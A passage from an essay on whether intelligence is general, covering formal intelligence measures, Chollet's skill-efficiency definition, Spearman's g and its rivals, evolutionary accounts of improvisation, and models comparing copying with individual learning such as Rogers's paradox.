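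The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. If, to use invented numbers, a simple guessing game took 10 bits to describe and chess took 30, perfect chess would add about a millionth as much to the score as perfect guessing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore gets a very low score, because it played one complicated game superbly and could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would remain a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

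Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally in their measure of intelligence, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but then gives 58. If simple environments carry more weight, people who answer 10 will do better on average. The no-free-lunch theorems, in which all strategies do equally well on average, don't apply to this measure because they count all environments equally.

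General ability can be the best preparation for an unforeseen environment because it does well on average, but it can still lead to disaster in a particular one. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets a note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this version of the game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might survive.

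### Who chooses the weights

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is also a practical reason to hesitate, because the weights depend on the length of the shortest program that can describe an environment, not on how often anyone enters it. A classroom full of children would take a very long program to describe, so it would count for almost nothing, even though nearly every child has to cope with one.

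Nobody can compute K exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition.

A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs it. This often matters little, because a programmer can write a translator from one machine's language to another's, and the two lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. But a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

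Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment in which one first action earns the maximum reward forever and the other earns nothing forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards.

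With a different choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The agent that would rank first on the original machine can rank almost last on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is entirely subjective.

They regard these machines as unnatural, but report that an attempt to define a natural one failed. In practice nobody would describe everyday life with a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single choice, but the obvious reason is that people already know something about the environments they are likely to meet. The driver had to make the same kind of judgement about his chance of being sent to Leeds. An ability is general relative to some view of which environments matter, and nobody has yet found a formula that removes the need for such a view.

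### Learning quickly instead of knowing a lot

Chollet measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks rather than across every environment. For human-like intelligence, he chooses tasks that matter to people. He mainly objects to measuring skill alone.

Two pupils might get the same mark in a French test although one grew up in Paris and the other started French in September. The mark measures how much French they know, but not how quickly they learn languages. Chess skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person, since a good player must have learned the game. This inference fails for machines, because a developer can write the necessary knowledge into the program or supply far more practice than any human could have.

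Chollet gives the extreme example of a program that stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar old one. With unlimited practice data it could master any video game, but nothing it learned would help it with another. He also describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Wang likewise distinguishes what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and thinks only the second shows how intelligent it is.

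Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out technicalities, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the score is the average over the chosen tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start. Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives along the way and has not yet absorbed. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be worked out even by someone who has both the learner's starting knowledge and a perfect grasp of the practice cases.

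Suppose two apprentices start with a fifth of what a trade requires and reach the same standard on equally difficult work. The first learns the remaining four-fifths after hearing it once, so her priors and experience add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The second needs to hear it all twice, so his add up to 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8. Because the score is divided by this sum, hers is 1.8 times his, although an employer who tested their skill would find no difference.

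Chollet also insists that a test should use tasks that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Otherwise the developer may have solved the problem and given the system the answer. This requirement is very close to the definition of an unforeseen environment, with the developer in place of parents and teachers. If a child copes with a situation her parents drilled her for, her success shows their foresight at least as much as her own ability.

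In a footnote, Chollet applies the idea to schooling. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far would be badly prepared for later life. He suggests that this is why children play games and learn things that have no apparent use to them yet. He illustrates the point with labelled numbers. If −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", the simplest rule may be that numbers above zero are true. If the next number, −0.1, is also true, that rule gets it wrong, but a learner who kept both earlier examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right.

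The example shows that discarding apparently useless information can hurt performance. It does not show that keeping everything is generally better, because Chollet chose the third number, and the simple rule would have performed better if −0.1 had been false.

### Testing for the unforeseen

Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The test-taker sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind the changes, and applies it to a new grid. The test assumes only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are more or less born with, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts test-takers in unfamiliar interactive environments.

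By Chollet's definition, even a perfect score on such a test would not show how intelligent a system is, because that also depends on how much relevant knowledge and practice the system had.

Two papers also question the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is a fair worry about any single test, but less so about the definition, which leaves the range of tasks open. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether acquiring skills efficiently is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. The argument from an unpredictable future depends only on this weaker claim, because if quick learning helps people in environments that nobody prepared them for, it is valuable whether or not it is all there is to intelligence.

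### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether human beings have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had long been Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that there is no such thing. He argued that people are good at dealing with the physical world and with one another but bad at many other tasks, including chess. People seem general to themselves, he said, only because they notice only the problems they can conceive of.

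Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he held that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said the person would be hopelessly inefficient at the vast majority of problems.

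LeCun is right that efficiency matters to someone whose environment has changed. A worker who has lost her trade needs something she can learn before her savings run out, and being able to learn anything in a million years would not help her much. But the vast majority of computational problems never come up in anyone's life, so being bad at them does people very little harm. Hassabis has a stronger argument when he points to the range of things that people have learned to do. Even that range somewhat overstates their ability, because people do well with roads, forms and machines that they designed to suit human abilities.

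Chollet partly agrees with each side. He describes human intelligence as broad but highly specialised. He notes that people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They pack flat shapes well and solid shapes less well, and effectively cannot pack four-dimensional ones.

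Tools can overcome some of these limits. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but people have gone faster and deeper in machines, although their ancestors did not evolve to do either. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with this example. The supplement acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, even though the book's argument about the dangers of advanced AI relies heavily on general intelligence and its supporters have reason to present the concept as well understood. It roughly describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but admits that it lacks a way to measure environments and challenges that would make this description exact.

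*If Anyone Builds It* recommends asking how much something can learn rather than how much it knows. This helps when comparing a person with a mouse, which can learn a maze but not much more. It helps less when comparing two schoolchildren, or when deciding how much an hour of training would widen the range of situations either child could handle. None of these definitions establishes whether human breadth comes from one ability or from many evolved special-purpose mechanisms, because they measure what a learner achieves, not how the learner achieves it.

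## Do people have general abilities, or only many special ones?

The range of problems that people solve could come from one broad ability, a few, or hundreds of narrow ones, just as a cook could make the same dinner with one good knife or a drawer full of gadgets. The difference matters in an unforeseen environment, which may suit none of the narrow abilities.

### What Spearman found

The British psychologist Charles Spearman looked for a single broad ability in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He tested how finely people could distinguish sounds, shades or weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. His 123 subjects included village children, boys at a preparatory school for Harrow, and 26 adults. In one session, 36 village children each heard 80 pairs of tones and wrote down whether the first or second tone was higher.

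Spearman did not want to decide in advance what intelligence was, so he estimated it in four ways: by rank in school examinations, by the same rank adjusted for age, by teachers' opinions, and by common sense. For common sense, he asked the oldest child in one group to rank the others by their sharpness out of school. He then asked the second oldest to do the same, before the two could confer.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found positive correlations among a great variety of tests and in many populations, and call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman summarised it with one factor, g. Suppose tests of Latin, arithmetic and telling tones apart correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with g: 0.72 for Latin and arithmetic,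 0.54 for Latin and tones, and 0.48 for arithmetic and tones. For ten such tests, the ten correlations with g would be enough to reproduce all 45 correlations between pairs.

Real tests fit less neatly, because similar tests also share things that the others lack. But g is a good summary, and Spearman thought it was more than a summary. *Essence of g*, in Science News, reports that he had difficulty defining what g measured but believed that it tapped a kind of "mental energy".

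If everyone had a different amount of mental energy, scores would rise and fall together, but this could also happen for other reasons, so the correlations do not establish that people differ in mental energy. When Spearman tested 23 of the preparatory school boys on shades and weights, with no masters in the room after the first few minutes, some boys were zealous and others visibly indifferent. A boy who does not try will do badly at everything, so differences in effort alone could produce positive correlations.

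### Correlations without a single cause

Abilities might also help one another to grow. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. If clean lakes also tended to have more kinds of fish and plants, one factor could summarise how healthy each lake was. That pattern could arise because clean water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and so on, so biologists would not have to conclude that lakes contain different amounts of some "lake energy".

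In their model, each mental process starts at a low level and grows towards a limit of its own, and the other processes raise the level it finally reaches. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. With only two processes, the levels at which growth stops are

x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂
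x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the final levels of the two processes, K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach without help, and M is how strongly each helps the other.

If M is 0.5, a child whose memory and strategies would each reach 12 points unaided reaches 24 on both. A second child differs only in that her memory would reach 15 unaided. She reaches 28 on memory and 26 on strategies, so her advantage in memory improves both. If the unaided levels vary equally and independently from child to child, the final levels have a correlation of 2M ÷ (1 + M²), which is 0.8 here, even though the equations contain no general factor.

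Van der Maas and colleagues simulated the model with many processes and again got positive correlations throughout. The pattern holds even when a few processes hinder one another, as when a child's hours of chess leave less time for other things. The model may also explain why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly, since the processes have not yet had time to influence one another. The model shows that g could arise without a general ability behind it, but other evidence is needed to show how much children's abilities actually strengthen one another.

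A second explanation is that different tests draw on some of the same processes. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) is a modern version of this idea, which dates from the early twentieth century. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), every test draws on processes specific to its subject and on several processes of executive attention, which keep a goal in mind and block out distractions. Mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in the mind both require ignoring distractions, but only arithmetic requires number facts. In the simplest case, if two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated processes and share four of them, their correlation is 0.4. Two number tests share more processes than arithmetic and shape rotation do, so they correlate more strongly. Burgoyne (2022) notes that this explains both the positive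 correlations and the clusters of similar tests.

Earlier critics raised three objections to the idea. Some very narrow tests have high correlations with g, some tests that look unrelated correlate more strongly than some that look alike, and brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. The modern version is best at explaining the effects of brain damage. If an injury destroys a process that only number tests use, a patient may lose arithmetic and little else.

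On either explanation, g is more like a consumer price index than a temperature. A higher temperature makes a thermometer rise, but a higher price index does not make bread more expensive, because economists calculate the index from the prices of bread and other goods. Kovacs and Conway (2019) similarly describe IQ as an index of specific abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutual help is the right explanation, looking for g in the genes or the brain is useless.

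### What the argument needs

Baron's definition allows for several unrelated general abilities, so the argument from an unpredictable future does not need g to be one mechanism. Process overlap theory provides several candidates, because its attention processes work on words, numbers and shapes. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) argues that process overlap theory supports g theory, which it was supposed to replace. The mutual-help model is compatible with either answer, because some of the processes that help one another might be broadly useful, or they might all be narrow.

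Even a single g would not be enough for the argument. Test designers choose the tasks, so a correlation between two tests does not show that whatever links them would help in a flood. g also describes only how people differ. If everyone reasoned equally well, reasoning would contribute nothing to the correlations, even though everyone would still use it every day.

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo offers a description that suits the argument better in *Intelligent Behaviour*. He calls a system intelligent if it often enough behaves appropriately in many circumstances, adjusts when they change, pursues its goals and learns from experience. He deliberately leaves open what produces this behaviour, so a person with a thousand narrow mechanisms would qualify if together they produced the right behaviour. It remains to ask whether narrow mechanisms could produce behaviour that suits conditions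 none of them evolved for.

### How could evolution prepare people for something new?

Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, explain why this is a puzzle. Natural selection spreads a feature through a species when it helps its bearers or their relatives leave more descendants, over many generations and in most of the places where the species lives. The feature must therefore solve a problem that keeps recurring. If a problem arises only once, in one place, it is gone before selection can build a solution.

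Natural selection has adapted human colour vision to daylight, but not to every kind of artificial light. A banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, although it reflects much more red light at sunset, because the visual system corrects for the changes in daylight that human ancestors saw every day. It cannot correct for the sodium lamps in some car parks, which make red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

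Cosmides and Tooby call a mechanism that is well designed for a fixed set of problems a dedicated intelligence. They think people have hundreds or even thousands of these, for tasks such as choosing food, learning grammar and avoiding snakes. As evidence, they point out that one can fail while others work. In one task, a character called Charlie looks at one of four sweets. They report that a typical three-year-old can tell which sweet Charlie wants, but a person with autism and a normal IQ can tell only which one he is looking at. Adults with Williams syndrome, by contrast, are good at working out what others think but struggle with simple spatial tasks.

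They also doubt that a general method could achieve much on its own. If there are ten possible actions at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans, and someone with no idea where to start would have to search through all of them. Special knowledge shortens the search. For example, a person who feels sick tends to suspect something she ate recently, particularly if it was unfamiliar, rather than consider everything else she did that day.

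Yet people regularly use facts that no inherited mechanism could contain. !Kung hunters in southern Africa tip their arrows with poison from one local beetle species that is toxic only as a larva. Cosmides and Tooby call the ability to use such local and temporary facts improvisational intelligence. They accept that people have it and ask how selection could have produced it. Any answer has to identify something that recurred for selection to act on.

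### What recurs in a new problem

Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, proposed from 2004 onwards that new kinds of problems kept arising during human evolution. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, quotes three emergencies that Kanazawa imagined: lightning sets fire to a tree near the camp, the worst drought in a hundred years destroys the usual food, and a flash flood cuts one man off from the rest of his band. None of these would happen in quite the same way again, but Kanazawa argued that if such problems were frequent and dangerous enough, general intelligence could have evolved as a special adaptation to them, just as the fear of snakes evolved as an adaptation to snakes.

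Koenigshofer replies that this is a contradiction, because a problem cannot be non-recurrent and yet happen frequently. But new problems can arise often even if no particular problem recurs, just as a weekly pub quiz can have new questions every time. Penke and colleagues, whom Koenigshofer also quotes, have a better objection. Selection can build a special mechanism only for problems that have some structure in common, and Kanazawa defines novel problems simply as ones people's ancestors had not met before. Being new to people does not give a fire, a drought and a flood a common structure. Kaufman and colleagues add that rare events usually affect too few people to exert steady selection pressure on a species.

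If general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty, as Kanazawa proposes, it should help with recent inventions and make little difference to ancient tasks. Chiappe and MacDonald review some evidence that fits this prediction. Children learn to speak without lessons but usually need years of effort to read, and IQ correlates with reading skill at about 0.6 to 0.7. But they also mention evidence that limits on working memory affect how children learn language, so the boundary between old and new tasks does not seem sharp.

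Chiappe and MacDonald argue that people's goals recurred even when the ways of achieving them changed. People have always needed to satisfy hunger, for example. A hungry child can cry for a parent, copy a brother who has found the biscuits, or make a plan, and any of these that gets food will end the hunger. Similarly, the man cut off by the flood wants to rejoin his band, and any way across would achieve that. Because the goal guides the search and provides a test of success, selection could favour any mechanism that got results, however general.

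This solves part of the search problem. With a goal, the man can tell which outcomes count as success, but he still has to find one of the few plans that would get him across. Koenigshofer objects that Chiappe and MacDonald's theory is meant to do without recurrence but relies on it anyway, because they define an adaptation as something that helped "with sufficient frequency". He is right about the definition, but recurring goals still give selection something to act on.

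Their case for domain-general mechanisms is also more empirical than Kanazawa's. In one study, people's working memory correlated with their reasoning at 0.8 to 0.9. In another, patients with frontal lobe damage scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence than healthy people with the same crystallized intelligence. When people learn a skill, differences in g matter at first but disappear with practice, provided that the task stays the same. One would expect this of an ability that is mainly useful in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have also extracted a g factor from rats' scores on five tests, where it accounted for 34% of the variation, but in rats, as in people, a correlation does not prove a single mechanism.

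Chiappe and MacDonald's best-known animal example involves ravens faced with meat hanging from a perch on a long string. Some ravens pulled up a length with the beak, held it down with a foot and pulled again until they reached the meat. They worked this out suddenly rather than by gradual trial and error, and would not pull if the string held a rock. They may have been born able to do each step, but the sequence was new. In another experiment, pigeons that had separately learned to push a box and to peck at a toy banana combined the two skills to solve a problem that required both. Pigeons that had learned only one of the skills could not solve it.

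These results fit Cosmides and Tooby's own answer at least as well. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the parts of a new problem recur even if the combination does not. A person can see the same man as an animal, a heavy object, somebody's son or someone with beliefs, and each view engages different mechanisms. The man at the river can think of a log as a solid object, as something to hold and as something to sit on. Combining more views lets him consider more plans, while special knowledge keeps the number manageable.

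People also need to know where each piece of information applies. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of mushrooms that are edible here but poisonous three miles away. This fact is useful only with a label such as "here". They propose that people have a system of such labels, called scope syntax, to mark what is true only in one place, for a time, or in somebody else's opinion. The labels would be particularly useful when an environment changes, because someone who has labelled a rule as local has a reason to check it after moving.

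But Chiappe and MacDonald point out that a mechanism able to label and evaluate beliefs on any subject is itself general. This objection seems right, though it does not show that the special mechanisms are unimportant. Cosmides and Tooby allow for some general methods of inference among these mechanisms, so the two sides are closer than their terms suggest. They disagree more over how people handle new problems. Cosmides and Tooby stress attention to local detail, while Chiappe and MacDonald stress the ability to ignore it. In two studies of students, g correlated at 0.25 to 0.40 with performance on problems such as judging whether an argument with an unbelievable conclusion is valid. The man in the flood probably needs both abilities, since he has to notice this particular log and recall that wood in general floats.

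Cosmides and Tooby admit that nobody has a full account of how improvisation evolved. Their theory also implies that people should get stuck when a situation contains new elements, rather than a new arrangement of old ones. They say this seems accurate, but offer no experiment to support it.

Koenigshofer thinks something more abstract recurs. A neglected wound becomes infected, wind brings down an apple, and a fast river sweeps a woman away. The details differ every time, but each event has a cause. He argues that over many generations the details cancel out, and natural selection builds in the expectation that events have causes, that some things reliably occur together, and that similar things behave similarly. The man at the river can use these expectations to reason that a log will probably float because it resembles branches he has seen floating.

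If this is right, evolution supplied some of the assumptions that Hume's problem shows learning requires. Koenigshofer cites studies in which small children worked out causes by observing which events occurred together, and a law of generalisation from similar cases that researchers have confirmed in species as different as people and insects. These findings suggest that minds use such relations, but not that selection built a separate mechanism for each. Someone who expects events to have causes must still find out what the causes are. In Koenigshofer's own discussion of the fire, someone has to learn from experience that water or dirt puts it out.

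Koenigshofer calls his mechanisms specialised, but he also says that the relations they handle occur in nearly every problem. By the definition used here, they would be general abilities, as would scope syntax and the working memory that Chiappe and MacDonald emphasise. Whichever account is right, people can solve some problems that none of their ancestors met, which is all that the argument from an unpredictable future requires of evolution. The accounts differ over the limits of this ability. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, people will do well in an unforeseen environment made of familiar parts but badly in one with unfamiliar parts. If Koenigshofer is right, they should manage even unfamiliar parts once they have had time to see what causes what.

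### Does each culture define intelligence for itself?

The cross-cultural psychologist John Berry argued that there is no universal standard of intelligence, because each culture defines it by what its own setting demands. He called this position radical cultural relativism. On this view, Yup'ik children who can cross the tundra by dog sled are intelligent by the standard that matters there, whatever they score on a test written in a distant city. Such a test may measure little more than how closely the children's lives resemble those of the people who wrote it.

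This warning about tests is sound, and the positive manifold does not refute it. Researchers have found the manifold in many populations, but people could do consistently well on a set of tests because they are familiar with that kind of task. Cosmides and Tooby claim, without citing a survey, that people in every culture consider it unintelligent to apply rules rigidly whatever the circumstances. If they are right, cultures agree on at least one point about intelligence.

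One reply to Berry is that people leave their settings, and settings change. Suppose a herder's daughter moves to a port. Her knowledge of pastures is no longer much use, but her habit of checking whether she has taken a wrong turn may help her learn the bus routes, as it once helped her learn the grazing routes. Such a trait is worth naming even if neither community has a word for it.

A relativist could answer that whoever picks out the useful traits is still applying their own culture's idea of success. Baron's definition largely avoids this problem because it refers to whatever rational goals a person has. If the daughter wants to send money home, a trait that helps her do that counts, whether or not a psychologist values it. Coelho Mollo's description works in a similar way, since the same standard of appropriate behaviour can call for different conduct in a pasture and in a port.

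A more serious possibility is that very little carries over. Deferring to her elders may have served the daughter well at home, where they knew the land, but may serve her badly in a port they have never seen. The reply to Berry shows that a word for traits useful across settings would be worth having if such traits exist. Identifying them requires evidence about people who have moved or whose surroundings have changed.

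The reply also depends on how often such changes happen. If nobody left a place and nothing there changed, a trait would gain no value from being useful elsewhere, and Berry's local definition would be enough for its people.

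## When is it better to follow inherited routines than to work things out afresh?

A herder's daughter who stays in her home area can graze the goats where her mother did without learning why those pastures are good. This saves her the work of testing them and the risk of losing a goat to a poisonous plant. But if the good grass moves, she will keep taking the goats to the wrong place. Whether she should copy her mother depends on how often the grass moves, how much work and risk it takes to look for it, and how many of her neighbours are looking.

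Anthropologists and biologists have modelled this choice mathematically by comparing individual learning (finding out what works by one's own trial, observation or reasoning) with social learning (acquiring behaviour or belief from other people). Following an inherited routine is the simplest kind of social learning.

### Copiers and individual learners

In the best-known model, Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose members inherit one of two ways of learning. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, give a simpler version with these rules:

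- In each generation, one behaviour out of a very large number is right. It is worth *b*, and all the others are worth nothing.
- Individual learners always find the right behaviour, at a cost of *c*.
- Copiers pay nothing, and copy a random member of the previous generation.
- With probability *u* in each generation, the environment changes and everything the previous generation did becomes wrong.
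- Those who do better leave more offspring, who inherit their parents' way of learning.

Suppose the members are farmers in a valley where only one crop thrives. Planting it yields 10 sacks, and identifying it uses up 2. An individual learner therefore always ends up with 8 sacks, while a copier ends up with 10 or none.

If everyone else in the valley experiments, the first copier does very well. If the right crop changes in one generation out of twenty, she averages 9.5 sacks, because she gets 10 except when the crop has just changed. Copiers therefore leave more offspring and become more common. But they then copy one another more often, and a crop passed from copier to copier may be many generations out of date. If everyone copied, the whole valley would plant the wrong crop forever after the first change.

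Between these extremes, the two kinds of farmer do equally well and their shares stop changing. Let *q* be the chance that a copied crop is right. Copiers average 10*q* sacks, which equals 8 when *q* is 0.8. More generally, the two kinds tie when *bq* = *b* − *c*, or

q = 1 − k

where *k* is *c*/*b*, the cost of individual learning as a share of its benefit.

The value of *q* depends on the share of individual learners, *L*. A copied crop is right only if the environment has not just changed, which has probability 1 − *u*, and if the person copied had the right crop. That person was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or a copier, who was right with probability *q*. On average, then,

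q = (1 − u) × [L + (1 − L) × q]

Replacing *q* with 1 − *k* and solving for *L* gives

L = u(1 − k) ÷ [k(1 − u)]

This holds while *u* is below *k*. Once *u* reaches *k*, copying is never worthwhile and everyone learns individually. Rogers's original model has only two possible environments, so old behaviour is sometimes right by luck. The model still gives the same formula if copying carries no penalty.

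| Chance of change per generation | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 44% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Each percentage is the share of individual learners once the population settles. The middle column shows the farmers. If a generation lasts 25 years, a 0.01 chance of change per generation means one change every 2,500 years on average, and 4% of the farmers experiment. The share rises to 21% with one change every 500 years, and nobody copies with one every 125 years.

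Rogers also considered what would happen if copiers lost a tenth of the benefit they gained, perhaps because they spent time watching their neighbours. The share of individual learners in the 500-year case would then double to 42%.

In this model, the share of individual learners falls to zero only if *u* is zero, meaning that nothing ever changes. Even then, copying might not evolve. Rogers notes that when change is slow enough, natural selection favours behaviour that needs no learning of any kind.

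In the model, however, a few individual learners can supply a whole population with what they learn. This fits the claim that a society needs some members with general ability better than the claim that everybody needs a lot of it. But the model assumes an unlimited population. If 0.4% of people are individual learners, that is one person in 250, so a band of thirty might well have nobody who would find the new crop.

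Recovery can also be slow. In the 500-year case, every copier fails in the generation when the crop changes. In the next generation, 21% of copiers are right, because 21% of their elders experimented. The figure rises to 38% and then 51% in the following two generations, and reaches 91% after ten. The average of 8 sacks does not show that some families had none.

### Rogers's paradox

Once the share of copiers in the population stops changing, copiers and individual learners both average 8 sacks, the same as if everybody in the valley had experimented. Copying has spread without raising average success. This is called Rogers's paradox, because people usually assume that learning from one another explains much of human success.

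Copying helps at first. If half the farmers experimented in the 500-year case, copiers would average about 9 sacks and the valley about 8.5. But because copiers would do better than individual learners, they would become more common until their advantage was gone. Similarly, herders who share a pasture each gain by adding another animal, until the grass is so thin that nobody gains from the pasture any more.

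Slower change does not help either. McElreath and Henrich point out that copied behaviour ends up right with probability 1 − *k*, whatever the rate of change, *u*. In a more stable world, information stays useful for longer but fewer people collect it, and the two effects cancel out.

The more individual learning uses up, the more often copiers can be wrong and still do as well. If experimenting used up 6 of the 10 sacks, copying would do just as well even if the copied crop was wrong 60% of the time. An outsider might easily think the individual learners were better off, because their fields would look better and it would be hard to see how much their experiments had used up. McElreath and Henrich conclude that gullibility can be an adaptation. They suspect that even in the Pleistocene, under the conditions in which the species evolved, people did many things that didn't benefit them.

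This is only a possibility, since it depends on people copying as blindly as the model's copiers do. Rogers did not think his result showed that human culture was useless. He listed four things the model left out: people may copy successful individuals more than others, prefer the more useful behaviours, improve what they have copied, and choose how to learn according to how good the available information is.

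### Copying selectively

Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?*, found that the paradox holds if copying only saves people the effort of learning for themselves. It disappears if copying also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For instance, a farmer might try two crops in a corner of a field, plant the better one if the difference is clear, and otherwise copy her neighbours. She then relies on her own evidence only when it is good. Farmers can also start with what their parents grew and improve it a little, so that over several generations they reach results none could have reached alone.

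Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, propose a simple rule, which is to copy first and learn individually only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the valley, a critical learner plants her mother's crop, and experiments if it fails. If everyone does this and notices every failure in time, everyone ends up with the right crop. The cost of 2 sacks then arises only after a change, so the average is

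10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.9 sacks

compared with 8 if everybody experimented every time. Enquist and colleagues find that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once it is common, other strategies cannot displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment varies a great deal, or copying costs much more than individual learning.

The farmers need to be able to tell when a crop has failed. If each of them notices a failure only half the time, and otherwise keeps the wrong crop for life, the average falls to 9.4 sacks, still well above 8. It falls below 8 only if they miss about five failures in six. Farmers are unlikely to miss that many, because they can see an empty field. But when an illness usually goes away by itself, people may keep using a remedy for centuries without any sign that it does nothing.

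People can also be selective about whom they copy. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, compare copying a random person with copying the majority of three people and with copying the more successful of two. If the learner can always tell who is more successful, her chances of getting the right behaviour are as follows.

| Share of adults who are right | Copy anyone | Copy the majority of three | Copy the more successful of two |
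|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

Following the majority works well when most people are right, but just after a change most people are wrong. A farmer in the second generation to live under the new conditions would halve her chances of behaving correctly by doing what most of her neighbours did. These figures slightly exaggerate the danger because they count all wrong behaviours as the same, and three neighbours who are wrong in different ways do not form a majority.

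Copying the successful works in both conditions, and there is some evidence that people do something like it. Hybrid corn, which yielded about 20% more than older varieties, became available to Iowa farmers in 1928, and nearly all of them had adopted it by 1941. McElreath and Henrich calculated how fast it would have spread if each farmer had compared his results with a random neighbour's every year and tended to copy whoever did better. Under this rule, the corn would have needed an advantage of about 50% to spread as fast as it did, so the farmers were apparently responding to the difference in yield more strongly than the rule implies. However, the curve fits poorly in the early years, and McElreath and Henrich accept that other forces were at work.

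### Change within a lifetime and between generations

In Rogers's model the environment changes only between generations, so a farmer who has found the right crop can plant it for the rest of her life. The biologist David Stephens (1991), in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning*, argued for distinguishing change within a lifetime from change between generations. The first determines whether today's experience is a guide to tomorrow, and the second determines whether what suited the parents will suit their children.

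Learning is useful only if conditions differ from those of earlier generations and then stay the same long enough for the learner to benefit. It is therefore not simply an adaptation to change, as is commonly thought.

| Pattern of change | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Little change within or between generations | Fixed behaviour, such as a baby's reflex to suck |
| Slow change between generations, little within a lifetime | Copying elders, with some people checking |
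| Large change between generations, little within a lifetime | Individual learning early in life |
| Occasional lasting changes within a lifetime | Learning again after each change, or copying people who have |
| Constant change without any pattern | Fixed behaviour that does best on average |

Stephens compared fixed behaviour with individual learning, and the rows about copying follow from models like Rogers's. Copying suits environments that change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for elders' knowledge to stay useful. When lasting changes happen within a lifetime, peers are often better to copy than parents.

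The printers of the *New York Times* belong in the fourth row. In 1978 they needed to learn a second time, either on their own or by copying somebody who already used the computers.

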